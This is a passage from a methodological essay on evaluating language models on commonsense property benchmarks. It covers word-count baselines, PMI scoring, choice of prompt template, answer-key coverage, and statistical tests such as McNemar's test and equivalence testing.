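- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for models having seen the test items in training
- compare models statistically
- analyse their errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

A word-count baseline can help with two of the checklist's recommendations, although the checklist does not mention word counts. These are to control for unrelated tasks and to check whether errors follow something other than the intended ability. The recommendation on reused data also applies to property benchmarks, because psychologists collected the norms to study people.

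Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people interpret the score as evidence of general logical reasoning. The same difficulty arises with a property benchmark when people extend a claim about listed adjectives to common sense.

### Comparing benchmarks with one another

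Cronbach and Meehl's approach needs results from more than one test. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should give less similar results (discriminant validity). A property benchmark's ranking of models should therefore be closer to the rankings from other property benchmarks than to the ranking from a test of simple word association.

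Yang and colleagues' figures allow a small check of convergent validity. By A@1, GPT-3 comes first on both the McRae and Cambridge norms. The other three language models rank in the order BERT-large, RoBERTa-large, GPT-2-large on the McRae norms and in the reverse order on the Cambridge norms. The rank correlation across all four models is only 0.2 by A@1, but 0.8 by A@5. Four models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a difference of two or three points on one of these benchmarks is weak evidence that one model has more commonsense knowledge than another.

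Similar disagreements occur in tests of coreference, a task related to common sense in which a system must tell which expressions refer to the same person or thing. In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found that different benchmarks ranked models differently and used competing definitions of the task. Language models with strong scores often failed when he changed the context slightly.

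Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a much larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capabilities and safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, excluded eight with saturated or unreliable scores, and correlated the model rankings on the rest. They also tested whether one ability score per model could predict its answers on two benchmarks as accurately as a separate score for each benchmark.

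Benchmarks of reasoning and benchmarks of knowledge were hard to tell apart. They ranked models about as similarly across the two groups as within them, and a single ability score predicted the answers on both almost as well as separate scores did. In contrast, safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked models differently. Desai and colleagues caution that this may reflect the variety within a concept such as bias and does not necessarily mean that the benchmarks are poor.

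The format of a test also affected the rankings. Desai and colleagues divided tests into multiple-choice questions, free answers scored by exact match, and free answers graded by another model. Under this division, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). In both the McRae and Cambridge property tests, models rank adjectives to fill a blank, so even close agreement between the two could partly reflect their shared format. Agreement with a test in which models judge whether statements such as "strawberries are red" are true would be stronger evidence.

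Desai and colleagues also compared individual benchmarks with benchmarks that have a different label. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, had an average correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks. Many BBQ questions require the model to notice that a passage does not contain the answer, so poor reasoning can look like bias. A similar test could show whether scores on a property benchmark correlate more strongly with scores on word-association tests or on other tests of everyday knowledge.

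Model size complicates such comparisons, because larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that a standard method for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often produced a proxy for model size. He proposed a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. It predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that extracts abilities without allowing for that error. A high correlation between a property benchmark and a reasoning test may therefore show only that large models do well on both. Comparing models of similar size, or adjusting for size, would better test whether the remaining differences reflect everyday knowledge or word association.

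## Building a fair word-count baseline

To build a count baseline, a researcher must choose a text collection, a word pattern, the maximum distance between adjective and noun, a formula, and a way to treat pairs that never occur. The best choices depend on what the baseline is meant to test. To test whether counting alone can pass a benchmark, the researcher can use any large collection and should make the baseline as good as counting allows. To test whether a particular model's score could come from word counts, the researcher should count words in that model's training text.

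### Which text to count

Google publishes two sets of n-gram tables, one from books and one from the web. The Google Books tables give counts for each year of publication, and since 2012 they have also marked parts of speech, which helps to separate "orange" the colour from "orange" the fruit. The web tables, which the best-known baselines use, are closer to a modern model's training text, much of which comes from web pages. Both sets leave out sequences that occur fewer than 40 times, so a pair missing from the tables may still occur in the source text.

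The web tables also gave the baseline far more text than some of the models had. BERT learned from about 3.3 billion words, roughly a 300th of the trillion words behind Google's table. At the rates in that table, BERT's training text would contain "white ambulance" about twice and "red ambulance" once at most. The tie on the McRae norms is therefore weak evidence that BERT could have relied on such counts.

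Researchers can now count word sequences in a model's own training text if its developers have published it. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search index that makes this practical. A full table of five-token sequences for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens would need 28 terabytes, and tables of longer sequences would be larger. Infini-gram instead stores the text once, with a list of every position in it, sorted by the text that follows, as in a dictionary. All the places where "red strawberry" begins are next to each other in this list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and the last. For the same collection, the index needs about 10 terabytes, counts a sequence of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average, and keeps rare pairs.

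Liu and colleagues indexed four open collections totaling about five trillion tokens. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* also lists an index of about 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model from 2025. Searches match exact sequences, so "red strawberry", "Red strawberry" and "red strawberries" must be searched separately. A baseline that counts only one of these forms is weaker than it needs to be.

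When a model's training text is unpublished, researchers have to count words in a substitute. Nava and Wyart used the English Wikipedia for their comparison with Gemma 2B. Counting took about 48 hours on an Apple M4 computer, so such a baseline does not need a large budget. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* offers some support for substitutes, because its overall patterns changed little when the analysis was repeated with counts from a collection that the models had not learned from. However, these patterns are averages over tens of thousands of words in ordinary sentences. A rare pair such as "loud ambulance" may occur in one collection and not in another, so a substitute is riskier when a conclusion depends on individual nouns.

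The baseline's text may also contain the test itself. Liu and colleagues removed documents that overlapped heavily with their evaluation text, because a counting system could otherwise copy the answers. On a property benchmark, the baseline could copy them from a web page that reproduces the feature norms. But if the language model was trained on the same page, removing it only from the baseline's text would favour the model. A researcher can report the baseline's score with and without such pages.

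### Before or after the noun

A baseline can count adjectives before the noun, as in "red strawberry", or after it, as in "strawberries are red". The first pattern is usually more common, so it leaves fewer noun-adjective pairs without a count. But writers often use it to pick out a particular kind, such as "wild strawberry" or "frozen strawberry". The second pattern has the same form as most cloze probes and often makes a general statement, though it also picks up temporary states, as in "strawberries are cheap this week".

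*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compares a strict and a loose count model, both built from parts of OLMo2's training text, for verb tenses rather than adjectives. The strict model counted verbs directly after the exact words of the test sentence, "In [year] there". The loose model counted any sentence that contained "in [year]" and one of the verbs.

The strict model's predictions were closer to those of the language models, with a cross-entropy of 0.34 to 0.36, compared with 0.61 to 0.78 for the loose model. But cross-entropy also depends on how evenly a count model spreads its predictions, so the researchers compared each count model with a version of itself that ignored the year. The loose model's improvement over that version was 0.02 to 0.05 larger than the strict model's in all four comparisons, so matching the wording of the test had no clear advantage here.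 For adjectives, it makes sense to report the two positions separately, because the more common pattern would largely determine the ranking in a combined count.

### Adjacent words or a wider window

A baseline that counts only adjacent words misses "red" in "a red, ripe strawberry". A wider window includes it, but also includes "white" in "strawberries with white chocolate". Recent studies have used very different windows:

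- The loose count model for verb tenses used single sentences, and split any sentence longer than 20 words.
- *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) uses a window of ten tokens in one direction, with function words removed, to compare verbs in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text.
- Nava and Wyart counted words up to 16 places apart in either direction.
- *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* counts two words as co-occurring if they are in the same 512-token piece of training text.

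The widest of these windows mostly capture shared topics. That may suit tasks like diagnosis, where a disease and its symptoms can be several sentences apart, but an adjective 300 words from "strawberry" probably describes something else.

Nava and Wyart reduced this problem by giving closer pairs more weight. A pair d words apart counted as 16/d, so an adjacent pair counted as 16 and a pair 16 words apart as 1. They did not count pairs that spanned two articles. A property benchmark could reasonably compare counts of adjacent words with counts within a window of about ten words. Infini-gram has supported such counts since June 2024, through a setting that limits the number of tokens between two search terms.

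### Raw counts, conditional probability and PMI

Let c(a, n) be the number of times adjective a occurs with noun n. Let c(a) be the adjective's total over all nouns, c(n) the noun's total over all adjectives, and N the total number of adjective-noun pairs. The simplest score is the raw count, c(a, n). The conditional probability is the share of the noun's total that belongs to this adjective:

P(a | n) = c(a, n) / c(n)

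For any one noun, c(n) is the same for every adjective, so dividing the counts by it does not change their order. Raw counts and conditional probabilities therefore give the same ranking for each noun. Top-K accuracy, recall and mean reciprocal rank are also the same, because they depend only on that ranking. The two scores can order pairs differently only when the pairs have different nouns, such as "red strawberry" and "red ambulance".

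Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the count with the number expected if the adjective and noun were unrelated:

PMI(a, n) = log [c(a, n) · N / (c(a) · c(n))]

= log c(a, n) − log c(a) + log (N / c(n))

The last term is again the same for every adjective, but log c(a) varies. For a given noun, PMI therefore ranks adjectives by c(a, n) / c(a), the share of the adjective's uses that go with that noun. This can reverse the order, as the invented figures below show. They assume a total of 100,000 for "strawberry" and 10 billion pairs in all, and they use natural logarithms.

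| Adjective | Count with "strawberry" | Adjective total | Conditional probability | Expected count | Count ÷ expected | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh | 900 | 9,000,000 | 0.9% | 90 | 10 | 2.30 |
| red | 300 | 12,000,000 | 0.3% | 120 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| edible | 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% | 1 | 20 | 3.00 |

Raw counts and conditional probabilities both rank the adjectives for "strawberry" in the order "fresh", "red", "edible", while PMI ranks them "edible", "fresh", "red". "Edible" moves from last to first because it is a rare word that occurs with "strawberry" 20 times as often as expected by chance.

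Raw counts favour adjectives that are common everywhere, while PMI favours rare ones, sometimes on very little evidence. If "vermilion" had a total of 1,000 and occurred with "strawberry" once, its count would be 100 times the expected 0.01, and PMI would rank it above all three adjectives in the table. A minimum count, such as five occurrences, prevents this. Another option is to correct only partly for the adjective's frequency:

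score = c(a, n) / c(a)^α

The ranking is by raw counts when α = 0 and by PMI when α = 1. In the example, the order is fresh, red, edible for α below about 0.57; fresh, edible, red for α between about 0.57 and 0.85; and edible, fresh, red for α above about 0.85. A researcher who tries several values should choose one using nouns that are not in the test.

Nava and Wyart used a related score, 2(r − 1) / (r + 1), where r is the count divided by the expected count. It is close to PMI when r is near 1. For a single noun, it ranks properties in the same order as PMI, with scores of 1.81 for "edible", 1.64 for "fresh" and 0.86 for "red". Its advantage is that a pair with no occurrences scores −2, whereas its PMI would be minus infinity.

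### Pairs with no count

Yang and colleagues had no bigram count for 15% of the correct pairs in the McRae norms (about 240 pairs) and 26% in the Cambridge (CSLB) norms (about 1,040 pairs).

They scored these pairs zero, so a correct adjective in one of them ties for last place with every other adjective that has no count with the noun. The order within this group may depend on something irrelevant, such as alphabetical order. Suppose that only six of the 209 McRae adjectives have a count with a noun. Four of the 203 tied adjectives then fill the rest of the top ten. In a random order, a correct adjective from this group would have about a 2% chance of being one of the four. Averaging the score over many random orders removes the influence of alphabetical order.

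Zero counts explain only a minority of the baseline's misses. On the McRae norms, the baseline placed 47.7% of the correct adjectives in its first ten answers and missed about 52%. Pairs without a count can account for roughly 15 of those 52 percentage points. In the other cases, the correct adjective had a count, but at least ten other adjectives had counts at least as high.

Smoothing replaces zeros with small positive numbers. The simplest method adds one to every count, as the researchers did for the verb tenses. With raw counts, this leaves the ranking unchanged, and adjectives tied at zero become tied at one. With PMI, it can distort the ranking. Suppose an unrelated adjective has a total of 100 and never occurs with "strawberry". If the researcher adds one to the pair counts but not to the totals, the share of its occurrences that are with "strawberry" becomes 1/100, far above the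 21/100,000 for "edible", and it ranks first. Adding one to every pair in the table and then recalculating the totals fixes this. With 50,000 nouns, the adjective's total becomes 50,100 and its share falls to 0.00002, below all three adjectives in the example.

Backoff uses a shorter sequence when the full one is missing. *Language Model Behavioral Phases* uses a method called Stupid Backoff, which Google researchers introduced for machine translation in 2007. Applied to "strawberries are red", it would work as follows:

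1. If "strawberries are red" occurs, the score is its count divided by the count of "strawberries are".
2. If not, the score is 0.4 times the count of "are red" divided by the count of "are".
3. If "are red" does not occur either, the score is 0.4² times the share of all words that are "red".

An adjective that reaches the second step gets the same score for every noun. It can also rank above adjectives that do occur with the noun. Suppose "juicy" follows "strawberries are" 0.05% of the time and "important" never does. If "important" follows "are" 0.5% of the time, it scores 0.2% and ranks above "juicy". For a property benchmark, it is safer to rank the adjectives that occur with the noun first and use backoff only to order the rest.

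Liu and colleagues use a different rule, which shortens the sequence only when the words before the blank never occur. If "most strawberries are" occurs 12 times, the estimate uses only those 12 cases, and nearly all the candidate adjectives get zero. In their tests on ordinary text, more than half of the estimates allowed only one next token. The method predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, against 29% for a 5-gram model, but it is poorly suited to ranking 209 adjectives.

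### A ladder of baselines

Comparing a series of count baselines, each using more information than the last, can help to show which kind of information produces a score, which a single baseline does not show.

| Baseline | How it ranks adjectives for a noun | What its gain over the previous step isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | In a random order | Nothing; it gives the score expected from guessing |
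| Adjective frequency | By frequency in the text, ignoring the noun | Benefit from preferring common adjectives |
| Bigram | By how often the adjective is next to the noun | Information about the particular noun |
| Windowed PMI | By co-occurrence within several words, corrected for frequency | Evidence from nearby words, and the effect of the correction |
| Static word vectors | By similarity between the vectors of the noun and the adjective | Information from other words used in similar contexts |

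The random score is easy to calculate exactly. With 209 candidates, a random order places 10/209, or 4.8%, of the correct adjectives in the top ten on average. Yang and colleagues report 1.4% for their random ranking of the McRae norms, but 3.8% and 5.0% for the two parts of the same data. Calculating the score avoids such differences.

Yang and colleagues did not report a baseline that uses adjective frequency alone, so it is unclear how much of the bigram baseline's A@1 of 23.4% comes from preferring common adjectives such as "white" and "small", which may fit many nouns. A shuffled baseline, like the one Nava and Wyart used for word vectors, could also check this by giving each noun the bigram counts of a different noun. For example, "strawberry" might get the counts for "ambulance". If the score hardly fell, the counts would contain little useful information about particular nouns. Nava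 and Wyart also shuffled vectors within small groups of related words. A similar test could swap the counts for "strawberry" and "raspberry" to show whether they distinguish one fruit from another or only fruit from vehicles.

Moving from bigram counts to windowed PMI changes both the window and the formula. A researcher can find out which change matters by adding PMI for adjacent words and raw counts for the wider window as baselines.

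Word vectors can connect "strawberry" with an adjective that never occurs near it, because the adjective occurs near similar nouns such as "raspberry". But if the vectors and the counts come from different text, a difference in their results could be due to either the method or the text. Nava and Wyart avoided this problem by calculating their vectors from their own table of counts. Vectors can also reflect word frequency. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases*, similarity scores from one set of vectors had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 with word frequency, compared with 0.34 to 0.35 for another set. The paper therefore used a single regression with word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity to estimate the contribution of each while holding the others constant.

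### Signs of a weak or overly strong baseline

A baseline is probably too weak if it scores little better than adjective frequency alone, or if its score changes noticeably when tied adjectives are reordered. A large share of correct pairs with no count is another warning sign, but it has to be compared with the share among incorrect pairs. Knowing whether a pair occurs would be very informative if 15% of the correct pairs and 80% of the incorrect ones had no count, but useless if both figures were 15%. Reading the baseline's first five answers for about 20 nouns also reveals simple faults, such as missing plurals or, when there is no fixed list of candidates, words that are not adjectives.

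A baseline is too strong if it uses information that counting cannot supply. This happens when a researcher chooses the window or formula by its score on the test nouns, when the text includes the answer key, or when another language model helps prepare the input. Picking the better of two count baselines separately for each noun has the same effect, because it requires knowing the right answer. A baseline built from much more text than the model was trained on is also too strong for judging what that model could have learned by counting, but not for judging whether counting can pass the benchmark.

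## Scoring both systems alike and measuring the difference

A language model and a word-count baseline can tie under one set of scoring rules and differ clearly under another. Most of these rules look like technical details, and researchers sometimes apply them to only one of the two systems.

### Open and closed lists of answers

A system can answer with any word if the list is open, but must choose from fixed candidates if it is closed. A word-count baseline often scores lower with an open list, because nouns such as "kitchen" in "kitchen knife" then compete with the adjectives.

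Restricting answers to a closed list also helps language models. For "all balloons are ___", Apidianaki and Garí Soler report that BERT's first ten answers were empty, free, flown, filled, lit, inflated, green, destroyed, closed and used. Allowing only adjectives from the norms would probably remove "flown" and "destroyed" and raise the rank of "green".

The accuracy of random guessing also depends on the length of the list. A random first answer is right for 9% of nouns when the list has eleven colours and each noun has one correct answer, but for only 1.5% when the list has the 209 McRae adjectives and each noun has about three.

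The comparison with GPT-3 mixed two kinds of list. GPT-3 wrote its own adjectives after seeing one worked example, while the other systems ranked a closed list of adjectives without one. Because GPT-3 did not rank the full list, Yang and colleagues could not calculate its mean reciprocal rank.

It is hard to predict which side such a mismatch favours. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two ways of scoring language models on the same multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the evaluators ranked the options by probability, but 45.7% when it wrote out its answers. With the same change in method, Qwen3.6 rose from 59.2% to 85.9%.

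Researchers who want to test current commercial models may have to let the models produce words from an open list, because the services that the same study used for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 did not provide the necessary probabilities. They can still treat both systems alike by having the baseline also produce ten words from an open list, or by putting the closed list in the model's prompt and asking for the ten best adjectives.

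### Adjectives split into pieces

The formula for scoring adjectives that are split into tokens, such as "colorful," can also change a language model's ranking. Suppose a model gives "color" a probability of 0.002 and then "ful" a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole word is their product, 0.0018. Averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did, gives "colorful" the same score as an unsplit word with a probability of 0.042. An unsplit adjective with a probability of 0.02 would therefore rank above "colorful" by the product but below it by the average.

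Averaging can thus favour split words, but BERT still did badly on them. It splits the adjective in 106 of the 1,592 McRae pairs, and Yang and colleagues found that BERT-large placed none of these adjectives in its first ten answers. If it had found them as often as the other adjectives, its R@10 would have been about 47% instead of 43.6%, almost the same as the bigram baseline's 47.7%. Split words also tend to be rarer, so splitting may be only part of the cause. Scoring both systems again on only the unsplit adjectives would show how much of the gap comes from the split ones.

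### Choosing the test sentence

No sentence template suits every model. The table gives R@10 in per cent for six of the eleven templates that Yang and colleagues tried on the 50 nouns they set aside for development.

| Test sentence | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| a motorcycle is ___ | 17.3 | 23.6 | 27.5 |
| motorcycles are ___ | 21.9 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| motorcycles are usually ___ | 27.6 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
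| a motorcycle is generally ___ | 23.6 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| most motorcycles are ___ | 27.3 | 25.7 | 33.4 |
| all motorcycles are ___ | 20.5 | 13.5 | 31.3 |

BERT-large ranks last of the three models with "a motorcycle is" and first with "motorcycles are usually". Changing the plain singular sentence to the plural raises BERT-large's score but lowers the other two models' scores. Plural nouns may sound more natural, but Apidianaki and Garí Soler found that BERT splits 56% of the nouns in their plural templates into pieces, compared with 28% in their singular ones. Splitting had only a slight effect on BERT's success.

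Using one sentence for all models therefore favours whichever model it suits. It is fairer to choose a sentence for each model on development nouns and then keep it for the whole test, as Yang and colleagues did. They used "most motorcycles are" for BERT and GPT-2, and "a motorcycle is generally" for RoBERTa. Researchers who choose each model's sentence from eleven candidates should also use the development nouns to choose the baseline's count formula and word pattern from several options, but Yang and colleagues used only one of each.

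The researcher also needs to settle on one rule for choosing the sentence. Yang and colleagues say in their main text that they picked the sentence with the highest mean reciprocal rank, but in an appendix that they averaged over all their measures. The two rules give different results for GPT-2, since "motorcycles are generally" had the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.128, against 0.122 for "most motorcycles are"). With only 50 nouns, this gap is probably noise.

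Newer models may depend less on wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with twelve templates. They attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to wording to scoring by probability and to strict matching that rejects synonyms. If they are right, some of the differences between templates come from the scoring and are weak evidence about the model.

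### Keeping the best template for each object

A much more lenient rule picks the best of about ten templates separately for each object. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) used it in *The World of an Octopus* for small language models on CoDa, a test of the typical colours of 521 objects. Each model ranked eleven colours with every template. The researchers then kept the template whose ranking agreed best with human ratings for each object, "to give models ample opportunity to succeed".

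This rule selects templates using the human ratings, which are the test answers. Suppose a model ranks yellow first for bananas with one template and green first with nine others. The rule could keep only the template that gives yellow. Someone who wanted to learn the colour of an unfamiliar fruit from the model would not know which template to trust.

Even random answers gain a lot from such a choice. If a system ordered the eleven colours at random for each of ten templates, at least one template would have the right colour first for 61% of objects:

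1 − (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

Paik and colleagues' rule is less generous than this because it compares whole rankings, using Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If no colours tie, the best of ten random rankings would have an average τ of about 0.36. Counts from Google Books, with no choice of template, also average 0.36 on CoDa, so a system that ranked colours at random could tie with the word counts under this rule. A real model gains less than a random system would because its templates give similar answers, but the rule can still only raise its τ.

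The rule favours the language models, because the count baseline has only one ranking per object to choose from. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) retested RoBERTa-large, the best of the small models, with one common prompt: "It is known that most bananas have the color ___".

| System and rule | Right colour first |
|---|---|
| Google Books counts, one ranking | 36.3% |
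| RoBERTa-large, best template for each object | 37.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, one common prompt | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, the same prompt after five examples | 15.4% |
| Random guessing | 9.1% |

Scoring both systems alike turns the apparent tie into a 29-point lead for the word counts. Liu and colleagues conclude that the small models would score at chance under the rules they used for larger ones, although RoBERTa-large is the only small model they retested this way.

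The 7.3% may understate RoBERTa-large's ability. Liu and colleagues chose the prompt arbitrarily, and even GPT-3's accuracy changed by up to about six points when they rephrased it. RoBERTa-large's full ranking of the colours also correlated with the human ratings at about 0.26, so it was not random. On Memory Colors, the same model was right for 48.6% of nouns with a single template that Yang and colleagues had chosen in advance using other nouns. The Memory Colors nouns are easier because each has one typical colour, but the result shows that a small model can do far better than chance with one prompt.

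CoDa sets aside 103 objects for validation. A researcher could use these to choose one template for each model and one formula for the word counts, then score the models and the word counts on the remaining objects.

### Correct answers that the key leaves out

A short answer key lowers every system's score, but not necessarily by the same amount. Two graduates checked BERT's answers for Apidianaki and Garí Soler, judging ten adjectives for each of 90 nouns, or 900 in all. One accepted 426, the other accepted 291, and both accepted 224. Only 89 were in the McRae key. The key contains 355 adjectives for these nouns, so even a perfect system would have had at least 545 of its 900 answers marked wrong.

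The judges gave the same verdict on 631 answers, or 70%. Given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on 51% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which has the same formula as error consistency, is therefore:

κ = (0.70 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.39

The two judges reached only fair agreement, so BERT's score depends heavily on whether both had to accept an answer. BERT was right on 25% of the answers if both had to accept them, but on 55% if one was enough.

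Since the judges saw only BERT's answers, a fairer check would combine the first answers of both systems and remove duplicates. The judges would then see the remaining answers in random order, without knowing which system produced each one.

Giving credit for synonyms takes less work. Apidianaki and Garí Soler also accepted any synonym listed in WordNet, so BERT could get credit for "deadly" when the answer key for "bomb" had "lethal". This raised BERT-large's accuracy. Word counts should get the same credit, and their accuracy might rise as much or more. Accepting synonyms doesn't solve every problem, however. For "butterfly", BERT offered white, black, brown, green and blue, while the key had "colourful". A human judge might accept all five colours, but none is a synonym of "colourful".

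Researchers can also use AI to enlarge the answer key. Suresh and colleagues did this, and their enlarged norms seem to capture real knowledge. The team chose 1,424 comparisons, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser, on which the original and enlarged norms led to different answers. People's answers matched the enlarged norms on 86% of them.

An answer key enlarged by language models could still be unfair to word counts, because a tested language model may share those models' mistakes and get credit for them. Many of the added features also have no clear answer. At least five people judged each of about 10,500 concept-feature pairs, and they disagreed on about 40% of them. The researchers checked the AI's judgements only against the pairs everyone agreed on, so its accuracy on the disputed ones is unknown.

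A longer key can also create ties between systems, because it makes lenient measures such as A@5 too easy. With 20 correct features among 8,200 candidates, five random guesses include a correct one about 1% of the time. With 700 correct features, roughly the average in the enlarged norms, the figure rises to 36%. For such a key, the share of correct answers among a system's first ten would be a better measure than A@5.

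### How many nouns decide the result

On the McRae norms, BERT-large has an A@1 of 27.3% (139 of the 509 nouns) and the bigrams have 23.4% (119 nouns), a difference of 20 nouns.

Whether 20 nouns could be a matter of luck depends on how often the two systems were right on different nouns. McNemar's test uses only the nouns on which one system was right and the other wrong. As *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, items on which both systems have the same result carry no information about a difference. If the model alone is right on b nouns and the baseline alone on c, the statistic is:

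χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the systems were equally good, each of these nouns would be like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in that case. Yang and colleagues do not report b and c, but many combinations fit their totals, including these three:

| Both right | Only BERT-large right | Only bigrams right | Neither right | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 30 | 10 | 360 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
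| 79 | 60 | 40 | 330 | 4.0 | 0.05 |
| 29 | 110 | 90 | 280 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

The same lead of 20 nouns is strong evidence of a difference in the first row but weak evidence in the last. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, they would share about 32 nouns, close to the number in the last row. So we can't tell from the published percentages alone whether BERT-large was better.

The p-value in the middle row is so close to the usual threshold of 0.05 that the version of the test determines whether the result is significant. The study of Ukrainian grammar subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, to correct for the fact that counts are whole numbers. Here, that correction lowers the statistic from 4.0 to 3.61 and raises p from 0.046 to 0.057. A result this close to the threshold is best reported with its exact p-value.

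On Memory Colors, RoBERTa-large beats the bigrams by only five of the 109 nouns (48.6% against 44.0%). The evidence for a difference would be strongest if RoBERTa-large was right on all 48 nouns that the bigrams got right and on five others. Even then, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.0625, the probability that five coin tosses all come out the same way. Any other overlap would give a higher p-value.

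These tests need the result for every noun. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), a study of compressed language models, reports that such results were not saved in its pilot, so paired tests were impossible. The study of Ukrainian grammar includes such results for all 19 of its models. Yang and colleagues published their code and data, so another researcher could rerun their comparison and count the overlaps.

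McNemar's test suits A@1 and A@5, which score each noun as right or wrong. For recall or mean reciprocal rank, the researcher can calculate the difference between the systems for each noun and test whether the average difference is zero. The noun should be the unit of analysis in either case, because the adjectives of one noun are not independent. The researcher may also need to group similar nouns, such as "strawberry" and "raspberry".

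Testing many models and measures makes lucky results more likely. Comparing four language models with the bigrams on eight scores takes 32 tests. Even if none of the differences were real, we would expect one or two to have a p-value below 0.05. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their order hold up only if the analysis allows for both pairing and multiple comparisons. A simple correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four models and one score, the threshold becomes 0.0125, and the difference in the middle row of the table is no longer significant.

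Choosing the main score in advance also prevents researchers from looking at the results and then picking the score that favors one system. BERT-large leads by 20 nouns under A@1, but the bigrams lead by about 25 under A@5.

### Why a non-significant difference is not a tie

A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially if the test has few nouns. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that no difference is detectable with a small enough evaluation. If failing to find a difference counted as a tie, researchers could easily show that word counts match a language model by testing both on only ten nouns.

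To show that two systems are practically equal, a researcher first has to choose an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of five percentage points, one test checks whether the model's lead is below 5, and the other whether it is above −5. The researcher has shown equivalence only if both tests succeed. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

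For n nouns, the standard error of the difference is approximately:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. The table shows this interval for two of the possible McRae results, a possible result for the exact tie between BERT-large and the bigrams on Memory Colors, and an invented benchmark of 2,000 nouns.

| Nouns | Only model right | Only counts right | Difference in points | 90% interval | McNemar's p | Equivalent within 5 points? |
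|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 509 | 60 | 40 | 3.9 | 0.7 to 7.1 | 0.05 | not shown |
| 509 | 110 | 90 | 3.9 | −0.6 to 8.5 | 0.16 | not shown |
| 109 | 12 | 12 | 0 | −7.4 to 7.4 | 1.00 | not shown |
| 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 2.0 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.04 | yes |

In the second row, the data show neither a difference nor equivalence, and only testing more nouns could settle the question. The third row shows that even identical scores are not enough to show equivalence. If BERT-large and the bigrams were each right on 12 nouns that the other missed, a true difference of seven points in either direction would still be plausible. Showing equivalence within five points would require the two systems to differ on at most ten of the 109 nouns.

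The difference in the last row is statistically significant but too small to matter by the chosen standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports real cases of this. Four language models performed significantly differently in the two languages by McNemar's test, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's ten-point margin.

The number of items needed to show equivalence depends on the margin and on how often the systems differ. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a two-point margin for 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, but does not test equivalence on a 77-question official exam because the exam is too short. Most of the models in that study scored above 90%, so they could differ on only a few questions. Word counts and language models differ much more often on property benchmarks. If two equally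 good systems differed on a fifth of the nouns, a benchmark would need about 700 nouns, more than the 509 in the McRae selection, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points. If they differed on two fifths, it would need about 1,400.

Researchers have to fix the margin before they know the results, because a wide enough margin would make any two systems count as equivalent. They also have to justify its size. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses three points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, which is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for margins of five and seven points. For a property benchmark, researchers could ask a second group of people to list properties for the same nouns, then measure how much a system's score changes when these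 lists replace the original answer key. That change could serve as the margin, because a smaller difference between two systems would be weak evidence that one captures more commonsense knowledge.

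## Holding out concepts, properties and word pairs

Most held-out tests on property benchmarks keep some nouns or properties and their labels (yes-or-no answers from the feature norms) out of training. This matters for a classifier that learns from labels, but a count baseline doesn't use them. Testing whether counts explain a score therefore requires splitting the data by how often each noun and property occur together in text.

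### Similar nouns can supply the answer

Gajbhiye, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022) argued in *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders* that a trained classifier can answer correctly about a property without knowing anything about that property. In one benchmark, the classifier must decide whether peaches have the property "eaten in summer". Apples, bananas, oranges and pears have this property in the training data, so the classifier only needs to recognise that peaches resemble those fruits.

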